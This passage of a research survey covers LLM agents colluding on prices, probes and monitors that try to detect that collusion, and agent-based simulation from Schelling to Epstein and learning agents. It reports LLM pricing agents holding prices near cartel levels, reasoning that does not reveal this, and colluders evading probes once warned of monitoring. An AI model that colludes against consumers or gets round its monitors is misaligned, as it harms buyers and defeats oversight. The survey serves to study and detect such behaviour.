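Structural faithfulness did not reliably predict profit. GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning and still kept prices high, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profits and one of the lowest structural faithfulness scores. With only nine models, the rank correlation of −0.30 between the two measures ($p = 0.43$) is weak evidence either way.

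The two-seller profit gains are probably too high. The paper's appendix gives an equilibrium profit of 0.183 and a cartel profit of 0.316, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.338. Sonnet's average gain with one prompt was 1.04, which would mean the two sellers earned more than a cartel could. That would be impossible with correct benchmarks. If the reported gains were calculated from the appendix's figures, the corrected gains are about 0.79 for Sonnet, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku. Sonnet and GPT-5 would still be above the competitive level, and Haiku would be barely above it.

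Sonnet's low structural score may reflect its stable prices rather than misleading reasoning. In one run with three sellers, its agents referred to both rivals in their reasoning, but the prices showed only one of the six possible influences between sellers. The paper also shows Sonnet's prices settling near the cartel level within 20 rounds and staying there. If a price doesn't change, it can't show what influences it, and the synergy tests fail for the same reason. The intent labels have a related weakness, because two sellers that both hold the cartel price count as neutral.

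Lee and Park are right to conclude that monitoring an agent's reasoning can't be the only safeguard, but their title goes further and claims that such monitoring cannot detect collusion. They never tested a monitor that reads the reasoning and flags plans to keep prices high. By their own account, a regulator could recognise coordination from what the two Claude models wrote, because these models described cooperative intentions and acted on them. But a regulator who trusts reasoning because it is accurate would have no reason to investigate GPT-5.

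### Looking inside the model

While a language model writes, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, that its text only partly reflects. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise something in these activations, such as whether the model is lying. Two published detectors use activations to look for collusion. NARCBench, by Rose and co-authors, runs a probe on every agent in a group and combines the scores, and it reported almost perfect results. AcMAS flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents.

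Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that collusion probes mostly detect whether an agent was told to collude. In their main test, committees of three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds, then vote between a fair option and one that the colluders want. The colluders receive a secret instruction to steer the vote and, if there are several, a private channel. In some committees only one agent gets the instruction, so there is no coordination.

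The standard score for such detectors is the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen innocent agent. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Mohsin and Rahman found three ways testing can make a detector look better than it is.

A detector applied to the group after the vote has access to the result. A trivial rule that only checks how the agents voted scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Researchers should therefore score the group before the vote and include both failed and successful attempts to collude.

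The published detectors were tested on colluders who had all been instructed to collude and honest agents who never had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction with a note saying they had decided to refuse. NARCBench's probe did not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46), and Mohsin and Rahman's own version of AcMAS flagged 85 percent of refusers and 88 percent of colluders. They then trained a probe with refusers among the innocent examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But when they removed the instruction and the note from the model's input, the probe's score fell to 0.61, so it had relied mostly on that text.

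The third problem is that probes may beat monitors that read the conversation only because the conversation contains little evidence of collusion. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even a monitor that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 percent of attempts when it was allowed to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of innocent groups. Researchers should measure how much collusion a monitor could detect from the conversation before comparing it with a probe.

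The activations do seem to contain something about the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices still separated the agents that colluded from those that refused after the researchers had removed the instruction, with a score of 0.73. In another test, which they had registered in advance, they trained the goal of colluding into the model so that no prompt mentioned it. The probes identified these agents with a score of 0.995, but the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected some other trace of the training.

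The score of 0.73 is more relevant to emergent collusion, in which nobody has instructed or trained the agents to collude. But even in that test, the agents were responding to an invitation. Two pricing agents could gradually stop undercutting each other without ever making a decision that a probe could find.

Colluders may also become harder to detect if they know about the probe. When Das and co-authors warned colluding agents that they were being monitored, the probe caught fewer of them at the same alarm threshold, although its AUROC hardly changed. Mohsin and Rahman found that rewording the prompts was enough to make the promised false-alarm rate unreliable.

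### When most alarms are false

A monitor's false-alarm rate matters because most groups of agents are probably not colluding. Suppose 1 percent of groups collude, and a monitor detects 95 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the innocent groups. Out of 10,000 groups, 100 collude, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent groups, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about one in six, are correct.

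Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would make about half of the alarms correct, if the monitor still caught 95 percent of the colluding groups. But monitors usually catch fewer when the threshold is stricter. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained on free choices caught 45 percent of attempts. Among the same 10,000 groups, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

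An investigator can follow up each alarm with a second test. Suppose the first monitor flagged 95 colluding groups and 495 innocent ones, and the second test, like the first, detects 95 percent of colluding groups and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent ones. If the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, about 90 colluding groups and 25 innocent ones would remain, so nearly four in five of the remaining suspects would be colluding. But two tests that both look for similar prices will tend to flag the same innocent copies of one model. Replacing one agent's partner or wiping the agent's memory is more likely to expose such a mistake than analyzing the same record again.

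## When does growing a pattern in a simulation explain it?

Evidence that agents coordinate does not explain how they came to do so. Social scientists have long had the same problem with customs, market prices, segregated cities and other patterns that people produce without anyone intending them. Some try to explain such a pattern by growing it in an agent-based model, which simulates many individual agents. The best-known example dates from the 1960s, and its inventor first worked it out by hand.

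### Twelve residents in a row

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much segregation could result from individual choices that nobody organised. His main concern was segregation by colour in the United States, but his model fits any two groups that people can tell apart. In *Models of Segregation* (1969), he placed two kinds of resident along a line and let those unhappy with their neighbours move.

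In a smaller version, six residents of type X and six of type O live in a row. A resident is content if at least one next-door neighbour is of its own type. The residents take turns from left to right. A resident that is discontented on its turn moves to the nearest spot where it would be content, and the others close up or make room.

| Move | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | X O X O X O X O X O X O |
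| The 1st resident moves right past one other | O X X O X O X O X O X O |
| The 2nd moves right past two | X X O O X O X O X O X O |
| The 5th moves right past one | X X O O O X X O X O X O |
| The 8th moves right past one | X X O O O X X X O O X O |
| The 11th moves left past two | X X O O O X X X X O O O |

At the start, no resident has a neighbour of its own type, so all twelve are discontented. Only five have to move, because their moves also give the other seven a neighbour of their own type. The row ends up as four blocks, and half of the residents no longer have a next-door neighbour of the other type, although all of them would have accepted one. A row of pairs, XXOOXXOOXXOO, would also have satisfied everyone, and only the two residents at the ends would have lacked a neighbour of the other type.

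Schelling placed 70 residents in a line in random order, 35 of each type. Each wanted at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of its own type. At first, 24 were discontented. By the time they had all had their turns to move, eight others had become discontented, who then had theirs. The line ended in six blocks of about twelve residents each, though blocks of five would have satisfied everyone. On average, residents had more than five neighbours of their own type for each one of the other, though they had wanted only not to be outnumbered.

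### Epstein's standard

Joshua Epstein, who helped to build some of the first large agent-based models, turned this kind of exercise into a standard for explanation. In *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, an essay first published in 1999, Epstein (2006) asks researchers to begin with a *microspecification*, a full description of the agents, their rules and their surroundings. If running it produces the pattern, the microspecification has *generative sufficiency*. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2005) also requires plausible agents, following plausible rules, to produce the pattern in a reasonable time.

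His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", which he also writes in logical notation:

$$\forall x\,(\neg Gx \supset \neg Ex)$$

Here $Gx$ means that some microspecification generates the pattern $x$, and $Ex$ means that somebody has explained $x$. Under the formula, growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it, but Epstein explicitly denies that it is sufficient. A program that shuffled our twelve residents at random until they happened to stand in the final order would generate that order, but nobody would call this an explanation. Epstein's own example is a mathematical procedure that draws a lifelike fern. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, and no real fern grows like that.

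Critics say that simulations lack the rigour of mathematical deduction. Epstein replies that every run is a deduction, since each state follows strictly from the one before. This holds even for runs with random events, because a computer produces its "random" numbers from a fixed formula and a starting value. But a deduction does not have to grow a pattern. Mathematicians can prove that an equilibrium exists by showing that its absence would lead to a contradiction. Such a proof may give no hint of how to find the equilibrium or how a group of people could reach it.

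### Stable patterns and reachable ones

Economists and game theorists often explain a pattern by showing that it is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. Epstein objects that this shows why people would stay in the pattern, but not how they got there.

In the row of twelve, six Xs and six Os can stand in 924 orders, and 34 of these leave everyone content, including the row of pairs and the row with all the Xs at one end. Nobody would move from any of the 34, so stability alone can't explain why the residents ended up in one of them rather than another. An explanation also needs the starting order, the rule for moving and the sequence of turns. If the same residents had started in pairs, for example, nobody would have moved.

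Agents may be unable to reach an equilibrium that exists mathematically. Epstein and Ross Hammond built a simple game in which agents can reach almost none of the equilibria. In other models, agents can reach an equilibrium, but not within any period that matters to people. Epstein describes a model of economic classes in which the time needed to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. It becomes astronomical with more than 100 agents and a memory length above 10.

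People do not always reason their way to an equilibrium either. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, recalls an early experiment at the RAND Corporation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two RAND researchers, one of them the head of its mathematics department, played 100 rounds, a number they knew in advance. In theory, they should have defected throughout, because neither had a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither had one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Instead, one cooperated in 68 percent of the rounds and the other in 78 percent.

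Epstein's motto in the 1999 essay was narrower: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He limited the claim to how a pattern forms, and granted that an equilibrium proof arguably does explain why a pattern persists. This version is easier to defend, because explaining how a city became segregated requires an account of how people moved, while explaining why it stays segregated does not.

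### Different rules can grow the same pattern

A simulation that reproduces a pattern may still have the wrong rules. Schelling (1971) concludes in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* that we can't usually infer people's motives from the pattern they produce together.

Another model in his 1969 paper shows why. People from two groups of 100 enter or leave a single neighbourhood, depending on its overall mix. The most tolerant members of each group accept up to two people from the other group for each of their own. Tolerance falls evenly from there to the least tolerant, who accept nobody from the other group. The neighbourhood ends up with only one group. Now suppose the least tolerant 60 in each group accept nobody from the other group, while the remaining 40 are as tolerant as before. A stable mixture of 40 and 40 becomes possible, because the 60 in each group stay away, leaving too few people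 for either group to crowd the other out. Someone who saw the mixed neighbourhood might conclude that people had become more tolerant, when most members of each group had become less tolerant.

The model also gives the same results whether people dislike the other group or prefer a mixed neighbourhood but don't want to be too heavily outnumbered. And segregation can arise from causes other than this kind of individual choice. Schelling deliberately left out two of them, organised exclusion (legal or illegal) and the separation of rich from poor, and he allowed that his own subject might rank behind both. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America began.

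Epstein accepts that many microspecifications may generate the same pattern, and he regards a successful simulation as only a candidate explanation. If there are several candidates, researchers have to compare their rules with evidence about individuals, for example from psychology experiments. He considers it a luxury to have several, since nobody has yet produced even one for most social patterns.

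This is a reasonable answer, but it means the decisive evidence has to come from outside the simulation. Epstein makes a similar point about imitation. If a soprano sings behind a screen and a perfect recording of her is then played there, listeners can't tell the two apart, but they learn nothing from the recording about how people sing. An agent-based model could likewise match the data without showing how people produce the pattern. Researchers can find out by checking whether real people follow anything like the model's rules.

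A simulation built on plausible rules may still not explain the pattern it grows, because plausible rules can be wrong. Many economists find it plausible that people choose whatever serves their interests best, but Epstein rejects this on the basis of experiments. In 2023 he suggested that plausible agents should have emotions, a limited ability to reason, and a tendency to be swayed by others. These are better starting points, but a modeller can still write many different rules that include all three.

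### The abandoned valley

Epstein's example of what the method can do with real data is a simulation of the Anasazi, a farming people who left Long House Valley in northeastern Arizona around the year 1300. Archaeologists knew how many households had lived there and where, and had reconstructed water, drought and potential maize harvests for every hectare and every year from 800 onwards. Epstein and his colleagues placed simulated households where the real ones had been in 800, gave them rules for choosing homes and fields, and ran the simulation over five centuries.

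The simulated households settled in many of the right areas, and their number rose and fell at about the right times, with a sharp drop around 1300. But the simulated population was generally too large, and some of it stayed in the valley. Epstein suggests that the land could still have supported people, so the real inhabitants probably left for institutional or cultural reasons that the simulation did not include.

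The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that simulations of this kind show at most how something could have happened. The valley is a hard case because nobody can now observe how its households chose their fields. Epstein does not claim to have solved the mystery, and he grants that when a simulation fails, it may be hard to tell which assumption is wrong. His conclusion about the departure therefore depends on whether the farming rules were right. If real households needed more food than the simulated ones, or gave up sooner after a bad harvest, the environment alone might have driven them out.

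Showing how something could have happened is still useful. Davis's *Agent-Based Modeling's Open Methodology Approach* draws on the philosophers Caterina Marchionni and Petri Ylikoski, who call this a "how-possibly" explanation. It answers a what-if question without ruling out other explanations. Researchers can test it by changing the assumptions and checking whether the result still holds.

Growing a pattern especially helps with such questions because the modeller can change one rule and rerun the simulation. In Sugarscape, a simulated society that Epstein built with Robert Axtell, agents search for sugar and pass their eyesight on to their children. Agents who see further find more sugar, so average eyesight improves over the generations. When Epstein and Axtell let children inherit their parents' sugar as well, average eyesight stayed lower, because the children of rich parents could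 survive without seeing far. A graph of average eyesight alone would not have shown the effect of inheritance.

The same kind of knowledge matters for policy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could use equations for the whole population to estimate how many people had to be vaccinated. According to Epstein, the difficulty was persuading people who were misinformed or afraid, and it helps here to know how individuals form such beliefs and influence each other.

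### Explanations that start with institutions

The philosopher Daniel Little thinks that agent-based models sometimes explain a great deal, but denies that every good social explanation needs one. In *ABM fundamentalism* (2016), he gives the example of Charles Perrow's work on accidents in high-risk technologies. Researchers in this tradition trace an accident back through the decisions that led to it and compare it with other cases. They find that poor training, supervision and communication cause more accidents than careless operators or bad designs. Their evidence lets them reject rival explanations, although they have not grown an accident in a simulation from the choices of individual workers.

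Little's later essay, *Generativism* (2017), adds that much of social life is neither local nor decentralised. An army division advances under a chain of command, and auditors examine a large company according to a plan. Little thinks agent-based models can't represent this kind of coordination. He also points out that the models' assumptions are so simplified that adding detail about individuals will sometimes change the overall result. A simulated riot that resembles a real one therefore does not show that the real one came about in the same way.

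Epstein answers part of this in a 2023 essay. Modellers do not have to grow everything in a model, and they can include an institution such as the US Federal Reserve as an agent. If they had to grow every institution from individuals, they would also have to grow whatever produced the individuals, and would never finish. So Little seems to be wrong that these models can't include central coordination, since a modeller could easily add a commander who gives the other agents orders.

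But this answer doesn't help with the accidents. Under the broad motto, nobody has explained them until somebody grows them in a simulation. That is hard to believe when there is a finding that engineers can use to decide what to fix in a chemical plant. Under the narrower motto of 1999, the conflict mostly disappears. Perrow's approach identifies the features of an organisation that make accidents more likely, while a simulation could show how confused messages and missed inspections build up to a particular failure. Engineers would want to know both, but they could start changing those features without waiting for a simulation.

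### Searching for the rules

Schelling chose a rule and looked at the pattern it produced. In what Epstein calls *inverse generative social science*, researchers instead choose the pattern and have a computer search for rules that produce it. They specify the building blocks for possible rules and the ways the computer may combine them. They also need a search method, a measure of how closely each result matches the pattern, and a point at which to stop.

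The usual search method is genetic programming, which imitates natural selection. The computer generates random rules and runs a simulation with each. It keeps the rules whose results come closest to the pattern, makes new ones by altering them slightly or exchanging parts between them, and repeats this over many generations.

Vu, Probst and colleagues (2019), in *Toward inverse generative social science using multi-objective genetic programming*, used this method to study drinking in the United States. Their pattern came from national surveys, which recorded how many men and women drank, on how many days a month, and how much. They simulated 1,000 people over 15 years, starting in 1979. In the rule that human modellers had written, a person's disposition to drink was

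$$D = a\,p + (1-a)\sqrt{i\,d}$$

All the quantities lie between 0 and 1. The payoff $p$ is the pleasure a person gets from drinking, $i$ is how acceptable the person believes drinking to be, and $d$ is how common the person believes it to be. Autonomy, $a$, is how little the person cares about these two social norms. A person with $a = 1$ follows only the payoff, and one with $a = 0$ follows only the norms.

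The computer could combine these four quantities by adding, subtracting, multiplying, averaging, taking square roots and subtracting from 1. It tried 450 rules in each of 50 generations, searching for rules that were both accurate and short. It kept eight, each more accurate than any shorter rule it had found. Vu and colleagues then tuned the simulation's other settings for each one. The table gives the rules in simplified form. The error is the average gap between the simulation and the surveys, relative to the uncertainty in both.

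| Rule for the disposition to drink | Length | Error in the search | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1 | 1.243 | 1.118 |
| $p^2$ | 3 | 0.929 | 0.689 |
| $p\sqrt{p}$ | 4 | 0.783 | 0.630 |
| $p\,(d+\sqrt{p})$ | 6 | 0.675 | 0.599 |
| $p^2(1+a)$ | 7 | 0.495 | 0.395 |
| $p^2(a+\sqrt{a+p})$ | 10 | 0.457 | 0.427 |
| $p^2\big(a+\sqrt{\sqrt{a+d}+d}\big)$ | 13 | 0.452 | 0.412 |
| $p^2\Big(a+\sqrt{\sqrt{\sqrt{d}+i}+d}\Big)$ | 16 | 0.451 | 0.407 |

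Before the adjustment, the longest rule was the most accurate, though its nested square roots are hard to interpret. In its original form, it also subtracts a number from 1 and then subtracts the result from 1, which has no effect. Epstein expects evolved rules to contain such useless leftovers, much as animals do.

After the adjustment, the most accurate rule was $p^2(1+a)$, which leaves out both social norms. Vu and colleagues say that a rule needs both autonomy and the perceived frequency of drinking to bring the error below 0.5, but two of their rules with errors below 0.5 contain only payoff and autonomy. They are right that the gap between the best rule and the longest one, about 0.01, is too small to rule out an influence of social norms.

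The winning rule also explains less than its accuracy suggests. Vu and colleagues set each person's payoff according to how much that person drank at the start, so a rule built mostly from payoff does little more than assume that people keep drinking as before. For someone with the highest payoff and autonomy, the rule gives a disposition of 2, although the scale was supposed to end at 1. The researchers also measured accuracy over the same 15 years they used to search for rules, so they can't tell whether any of the rules would reproduce later decades.

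Epstein acknowledges that researchers still design part of the result, because they choose the building blocks. But the search makes it harder to mistake the first successful rule for the only one. In a study he describes, Gunaratne and co-authors had a computer search for rules that would keep neighbourhoods mixed in a version of Schelling's model. Under the top-ranked rule, agents found a neighbourhood less attractive the more residents of their own colour it had. It would take a survey to find out whether any real families choose their homes this way.

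A survey could also help choose between the two rules for drinking. They make opposite predictions about people who get little pleasure from alcohol ($p = 0.2$) but live among others who drink a lot and approve of it ($i = d = 0.8$). Under the modellers' rule, these people's disposition to drink falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as their autonomy rises from 0 to 1, because they stop following the crowd. Under the evolved rule, it rises from 0.04 to 0.08. Researchers could find such people, ask how much they care what others think, and see whether the more independent ones drink less or more.

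## How do learning agents differ from the fixed-rule agents of older simulations?

The residents in Schelling's model follow a rule set by the modeller from the first move to the last, and only their positions change. A learning agent changes how it acts with experience, so the rule it ends up following is one of the simulation's results.

### Three agents and a partner that always cooperates

Suppose two players play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, choosing at the same time in each round. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator nothing. One player always cooperates, whatever the other does, so the other earns the most by always defecting.

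An agent that plays tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Since the partner cooperates in round 1, the agent cooperates in round 2, and this continues until the game ends. The agent earns 3 points a round and never discovers that it could earn 4, because its rule doesn't use the payoffs. The modeller has to specify only the opening move and the copying rule.

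The second agent is a simple reinforcement learner, which Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, trace to a 1955 model by Bush and Mosteller. Its entire memory is one number, its probability of cooperating. After each round it compares its payoff $\pi$ with a fixed aspiration level $A$, which gives a stimulus

$$s = \frac{\pi - A}{D}$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between $A$ and any of the four possible payoffs. It then revises the probability $p$ of the action it has just taken:

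$$p_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} p + \ell s\,(1-p) & \text{if } s \ge 0\\ p + \ell s\,p & \text{if } s < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the learning rate. Suppose the aspiration level is 2, the learning rate is 0.5 and the starting probability of cooperating is 0.5. If the agent cooperates in round 1, it earns 3, and its probability of cooperating rises to 0.625. If it cooperates again with the same result, the probability rises to 0.72. If it then defects and earns 4, which is even further above its aspiration level, its probability of cooperating halves to 0.36.

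Against this partner both choices have payoffs above 2, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever one it makes. The formula implies that 29 percent of learners will defect in every round and 9 percent will cooperate in every round. The rest switch at least once before settling on one choice, and more than half of all learners end up defecting. The modeller specifies the payoffs, aspiration level, learning rate and starting probability, but not which choice the agent settles on.

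The third agent, from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), was a small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In each round, its prompt contained the payoffs and the results of the last ten rounds, but not the name of the game or the partner's strategy. In one game against a partner that always cooperated, the agent cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23.

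The researchers traced how the model makes such a choice by interrupting its written reasoning after every sentence and asking which kind of partner it faced and what it would do. In round 14 of a game against the same kind of partner, the first ten sentences repeated the prompt. The model then noted that the partner had cooperated in "almost all rounds", went back over the record several times, and by about the 34th sentence had concluded that its partner always cooperates. About five sentences later, its answers switched to defection.

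| | Tit for tat | Reinforcement learner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the modeller specifies | Opening move and copying rule | Payoffs, aspiration level, learning rate, starting probability | Model and version, wording of the prompt, length and format of the record |
| What changes during the run | The partner's last move | The probability of cooperating | The text in the prompt |
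| Against a partner that always cooperates | Cooperates throughout | Settles on either choice, more often on defecting | Cooperated for 7 rounds, then defected for 23 |

The modeller specifies only a few things for a language-model agent, but each involves many small decisions. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds, 30 times in each condition. Every agent received the same strategic character, but the format of its description varied. The agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with a plain format and 23.0 percent with a more descriptive one. The largest gap between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Anyone who rebuilt the GPT-5.2 simulation from a summary of the characters rather than the exact text could easily get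 the opposite result.

### Evolved strategies

Some older simulations also had agents that learned. The political scientist Robert Axelrod bred strategies on a computer in the 1980s, and Epstein proposed growing whole artificial societies with the same technique in a 1992 memo, reprinted in *Inverse Generative Social Science*.

Axelrod had invited experts to submit strategies for a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won, and it won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, then tested whether a computer could find good strategies without a human author. Each strategy based its choice on the previous three rounds. One round has four possible outcomes, so three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. A strategy has one letter for each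 history, C for cooperate or D for defect, plus six letters for the three rounds it assumes came before the game began. These 70-letter strings can encode about $10^{21}$ strategies, far too many to try one by one.

Each run began with 20 random strings. Every string played 151 rounds against each of eight tournament entries, which Axelrod had picked because results against them predicted results against the whole field. Higher-scoring strings had more offspring, which combined parts of two parent strings with an occasional random change.

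After 50 generations, most of the strings behaved much like tit for tat, making the same choice in 95 percent of cases. In 11 of the 40 runs, the typical string did substantially better than tit for tat. It defected on the first move, used the partner's response to determine whether it could exploit that partner, and established mutual cooperation with most of those it could not. No one who entered the tournament had found a way to do this.

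These successful strings had evolved against eight partners that never changed. Axelrod doubted that they would do well elsewhere, because they would lose their advantage if the partner they exploited died out. He therefore ran the experiment ten more times with the strings playing each other, so that each faced 19 others that were also evolving. Cooperation fell at first, because few of the random strings responded to what their partners did, and the best reply to an unresponsive partner is to defect. After 10 or 20 generations, strings that returned cooperation began to spread, since they did well with each other and lost little to defectors. Scores then recovered.

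The proof that a single Q-learner finds the best policy does not extend to two that learn together, because the consequences of each one's actions change as the other learns. Defecting may earn 4 early in a run, when the partner still cooperates, but only 1 in the same situation later, once the partner defects too. The learner's estimate then includes results from policies the partner no longer follows.

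What agents learn to do also depends on who meets whom. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) reports that two selfish learners who stay together typically miss the best outcome for the pair. When learners in a large population met only briefly and had some choice of partner, selfish learning could lead all of them to that outcome.

A learning agent can change its strategy, but somebody still has to write the learning procedure. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* makes this division explicit by holding each player's learning rule fixed while the player's strategy changes. Axelrod found that his strings reciprocated cooperation, and an explanation of that result has to include the breeding procedure and the partners the strings met as they evolved.

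### Fast and slow learners

In a 2002 paper, Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied what happens when two of the simple reinforcement learners described above play each other. Izquierdo and colleagues replicated the study and worked out why the outcome depends so heavily on learning speed.

In this example, the payoffs, aspiration level and learning rate are the same as before, and both learners start with the same probability of cooperating. If they make the same choice, each one's probability moves a quarter of the way toward 1, because mutual cooperation reinforces cooperation and mutual defection discourages defection. If they make different choices, both probabilities halve, because the defector's payoff reinforces defection and the cooperator's payoff discourages cooperation. On average, these changes cancel out at a probability of 0.37, and pairs that drift away from this point tend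 to return to it.

A pair can also settle into mutual cooperation. When both probabilities of cooperating are close to 1, nearly every round is satisfying and raises them further. Getting there takes a lucky streak, such as seven rounds in a row with matching choices, which lift both probabilities from 0.37 to above 0.9. Macy and Flache called this process stochastic collusion, but under the definition used here it is only coordination, because nobody outside the pair loses by it.

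The streak often fails. When each player cooperates with probability 0.9, their choices match 82 percent of the time, which raises both probabilities to 0.925. The other 18 percent of the time, one player defects and both probabilities drop to 0.45, so on average the probabilities fall. But a pair at 0.9 has a 44 percent chance of cooperating in every round from then on, and a pair that falls back can try again. After 512 rounds, almost every pair in the replication was nearly certain to cooperate.

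Izquierdo and colleagues then reduced the learning rate from 0.5 to 1/16. By the formula, a pair then needs almost 60 matching rounds in a row, instead of seven, to get from 0.37 to 0.9. After more than two million rounds, the simulated pairs were still close to 0.37. In theory they will all cooperate eventually, but over any practical length of time, a researcher who chose fast learners would report the opposite result from one who chose slow learners in the same game.

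Small mistakes also disrupted cooperation between the fast learners. When each player in the replication made the opposite choice from the one its strategy selected about once in a thousand rounds, cooperation broke down from time to time and had to form again.

Fast learning does not always help agents cooperate. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found that a small learning rate and little exploration favoured cooperation among learners that remember both players' last moves and take future rewards into account. A modeller who claims that agents cooperate because of the payoffs therefore has to vary the learning rate and the amount of exploration too, and do so for more than one kind of learner.

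The modeller also decides what the agents can learn. Izquierdo and colleagues note that most earlier learning models predicted that people would not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though many people do. Erev and Roth removed the discrepancy by letting simulated learners choose among whole strategies, such as tit for tat, instead of only between cooperating and defecting in the next round.

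### A policy that only looks harmless

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned against predicting the effects of a new policy from how people behaved under the old one, because they may change how they make decisions. This warning, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any simulation whose agents keep the same rules when the policy changes.

Suppose a government gives both players in the prisoner's dilemma an extra 1.5 points per round, whatever they do. The bonus doesn't change which choice earns more. A simulation of tit-for-tat players would show no change in behaviour, because tit for tat ignores payoffs. But learners with an aspiration level of 2 no longer have a reason to leave mutual defection, because it now earns them a satisfying 2.5 points instead of 1.

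Izquierdo and colleagues simulated learners with an aspiration level of 0.5 rather than a subsidy, but the two are equivalent because only the gap between payoff and aspiration affects the learner. Of the pairs that started with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, about 30 percent came to defect permanently. Without the subsidy, every pair would have eventually cooperated. When players made occasional mistakes, the pairs with the lower aspiration level drifted toward mutual defection in the long run. One mistaken defection was enough to end cooperation, while one mistaken act of cooperation made both players even more inclined to defect.

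This example assumes that the players never get used to the money. If their aspirations rose by 1.5 as well, the effect would disappear. Replacing fixed rules with learning therefore doesn't fully answer Lucas's critique, since a learning model also holds something constant that a policy might change.

A similar mistake is possible with pricing agents. If every seller in a simulation looks only at its own sales, requiring sellers to publish their prices will appear to have no effect. But the language-model agents that Keppo and colleagues tested charged higher prices when they could see each other's past prices.

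### Learning from the prompt

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, usually stay fixed during a run, so the agent learns only through the record in its prompt. Deleting that record erases what the agent learned from it. When Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, that agent went back to rejecting unseen work.

The length of the record limits what the agent can work out about its partner. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the record of Das and Dube's agent looked the same whether its partner was playing tit for tat, always defecting, or permanently punishing an earlier defection. In almost half of the rounds against tit for tat, the model ended its reasoning with the wrong conclusion about its partner's strategy. As defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook the tit-for-tat player for one that always defects, and it defected too.

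The short record was only one cause. In 94.6 percent of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. The model also expressed less confusion as a game went on, whether or not it was right. Cooperating once would have revealed the mistake, because tit for tat would have cooperated in the next round. The simple reinforcement learner with an aspiration level of 2 would eventually have tried cooperating, because the payoff from mutual defection is below that level. The language model treated the same low payoffs as evidence about its partner and kept defecting. A larger model might make this mistake less often.

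Poor reasoning can also go unnoticed when it leads to the right move. When its partner chose at random, the model recognized this only about a quarter of the time, but it usually defected, which is the best reply to a random player.

### Knowledge from training

A language model's training data very probably includes descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, along with accounts of cartels, price wars, social conventions and Axelrod's tournament, whereas tit for tat and the reinforcement learner start the first round with no information about the game. If a language model returns its partner's cooperation, it may have worked out that this improves its score, or it may be repeating advice from a textbook.

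An agent that knows about a game can still play it badly. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 defected in every later round after its partner defected once, which is much less forgiving than tit for tat. It also did badly in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 failed to follow the simple convention of taking turns.

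Researchers can make the game harder for a model to recognise by renaming the choices. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls them blue and yellow. This prevents the model from reacting to the word "defect", but it may still recognise the pattern of payoffs. Changing the description while keeping the payoffs can at least show whether the description affects the model's choices. When Ye and colleagues presented the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, the cooperation rate changed by up to 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 agents and up to 3.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

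Models from different companies also start with different tendencies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models by playing them against 13 fixed strategies, so that any differences come from the models and not from partners adapting to them. The models behave similarly in competitive games but differently where cooperation is possible.

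Epstein's standard requires a full description of the agents, which a modeller cannot give for language-model agents. A reader can check every line of a tit-for-tat program and every setting of a reinforcement learner. A language-model agent also depends on what its weights contain, which the modeller did not write and can examine only in part. Researchers can name the exact model and, if its weights are public, save a copy. Others can then repeat the run, but repeating it does not show which of the model's tendencies produced the result.

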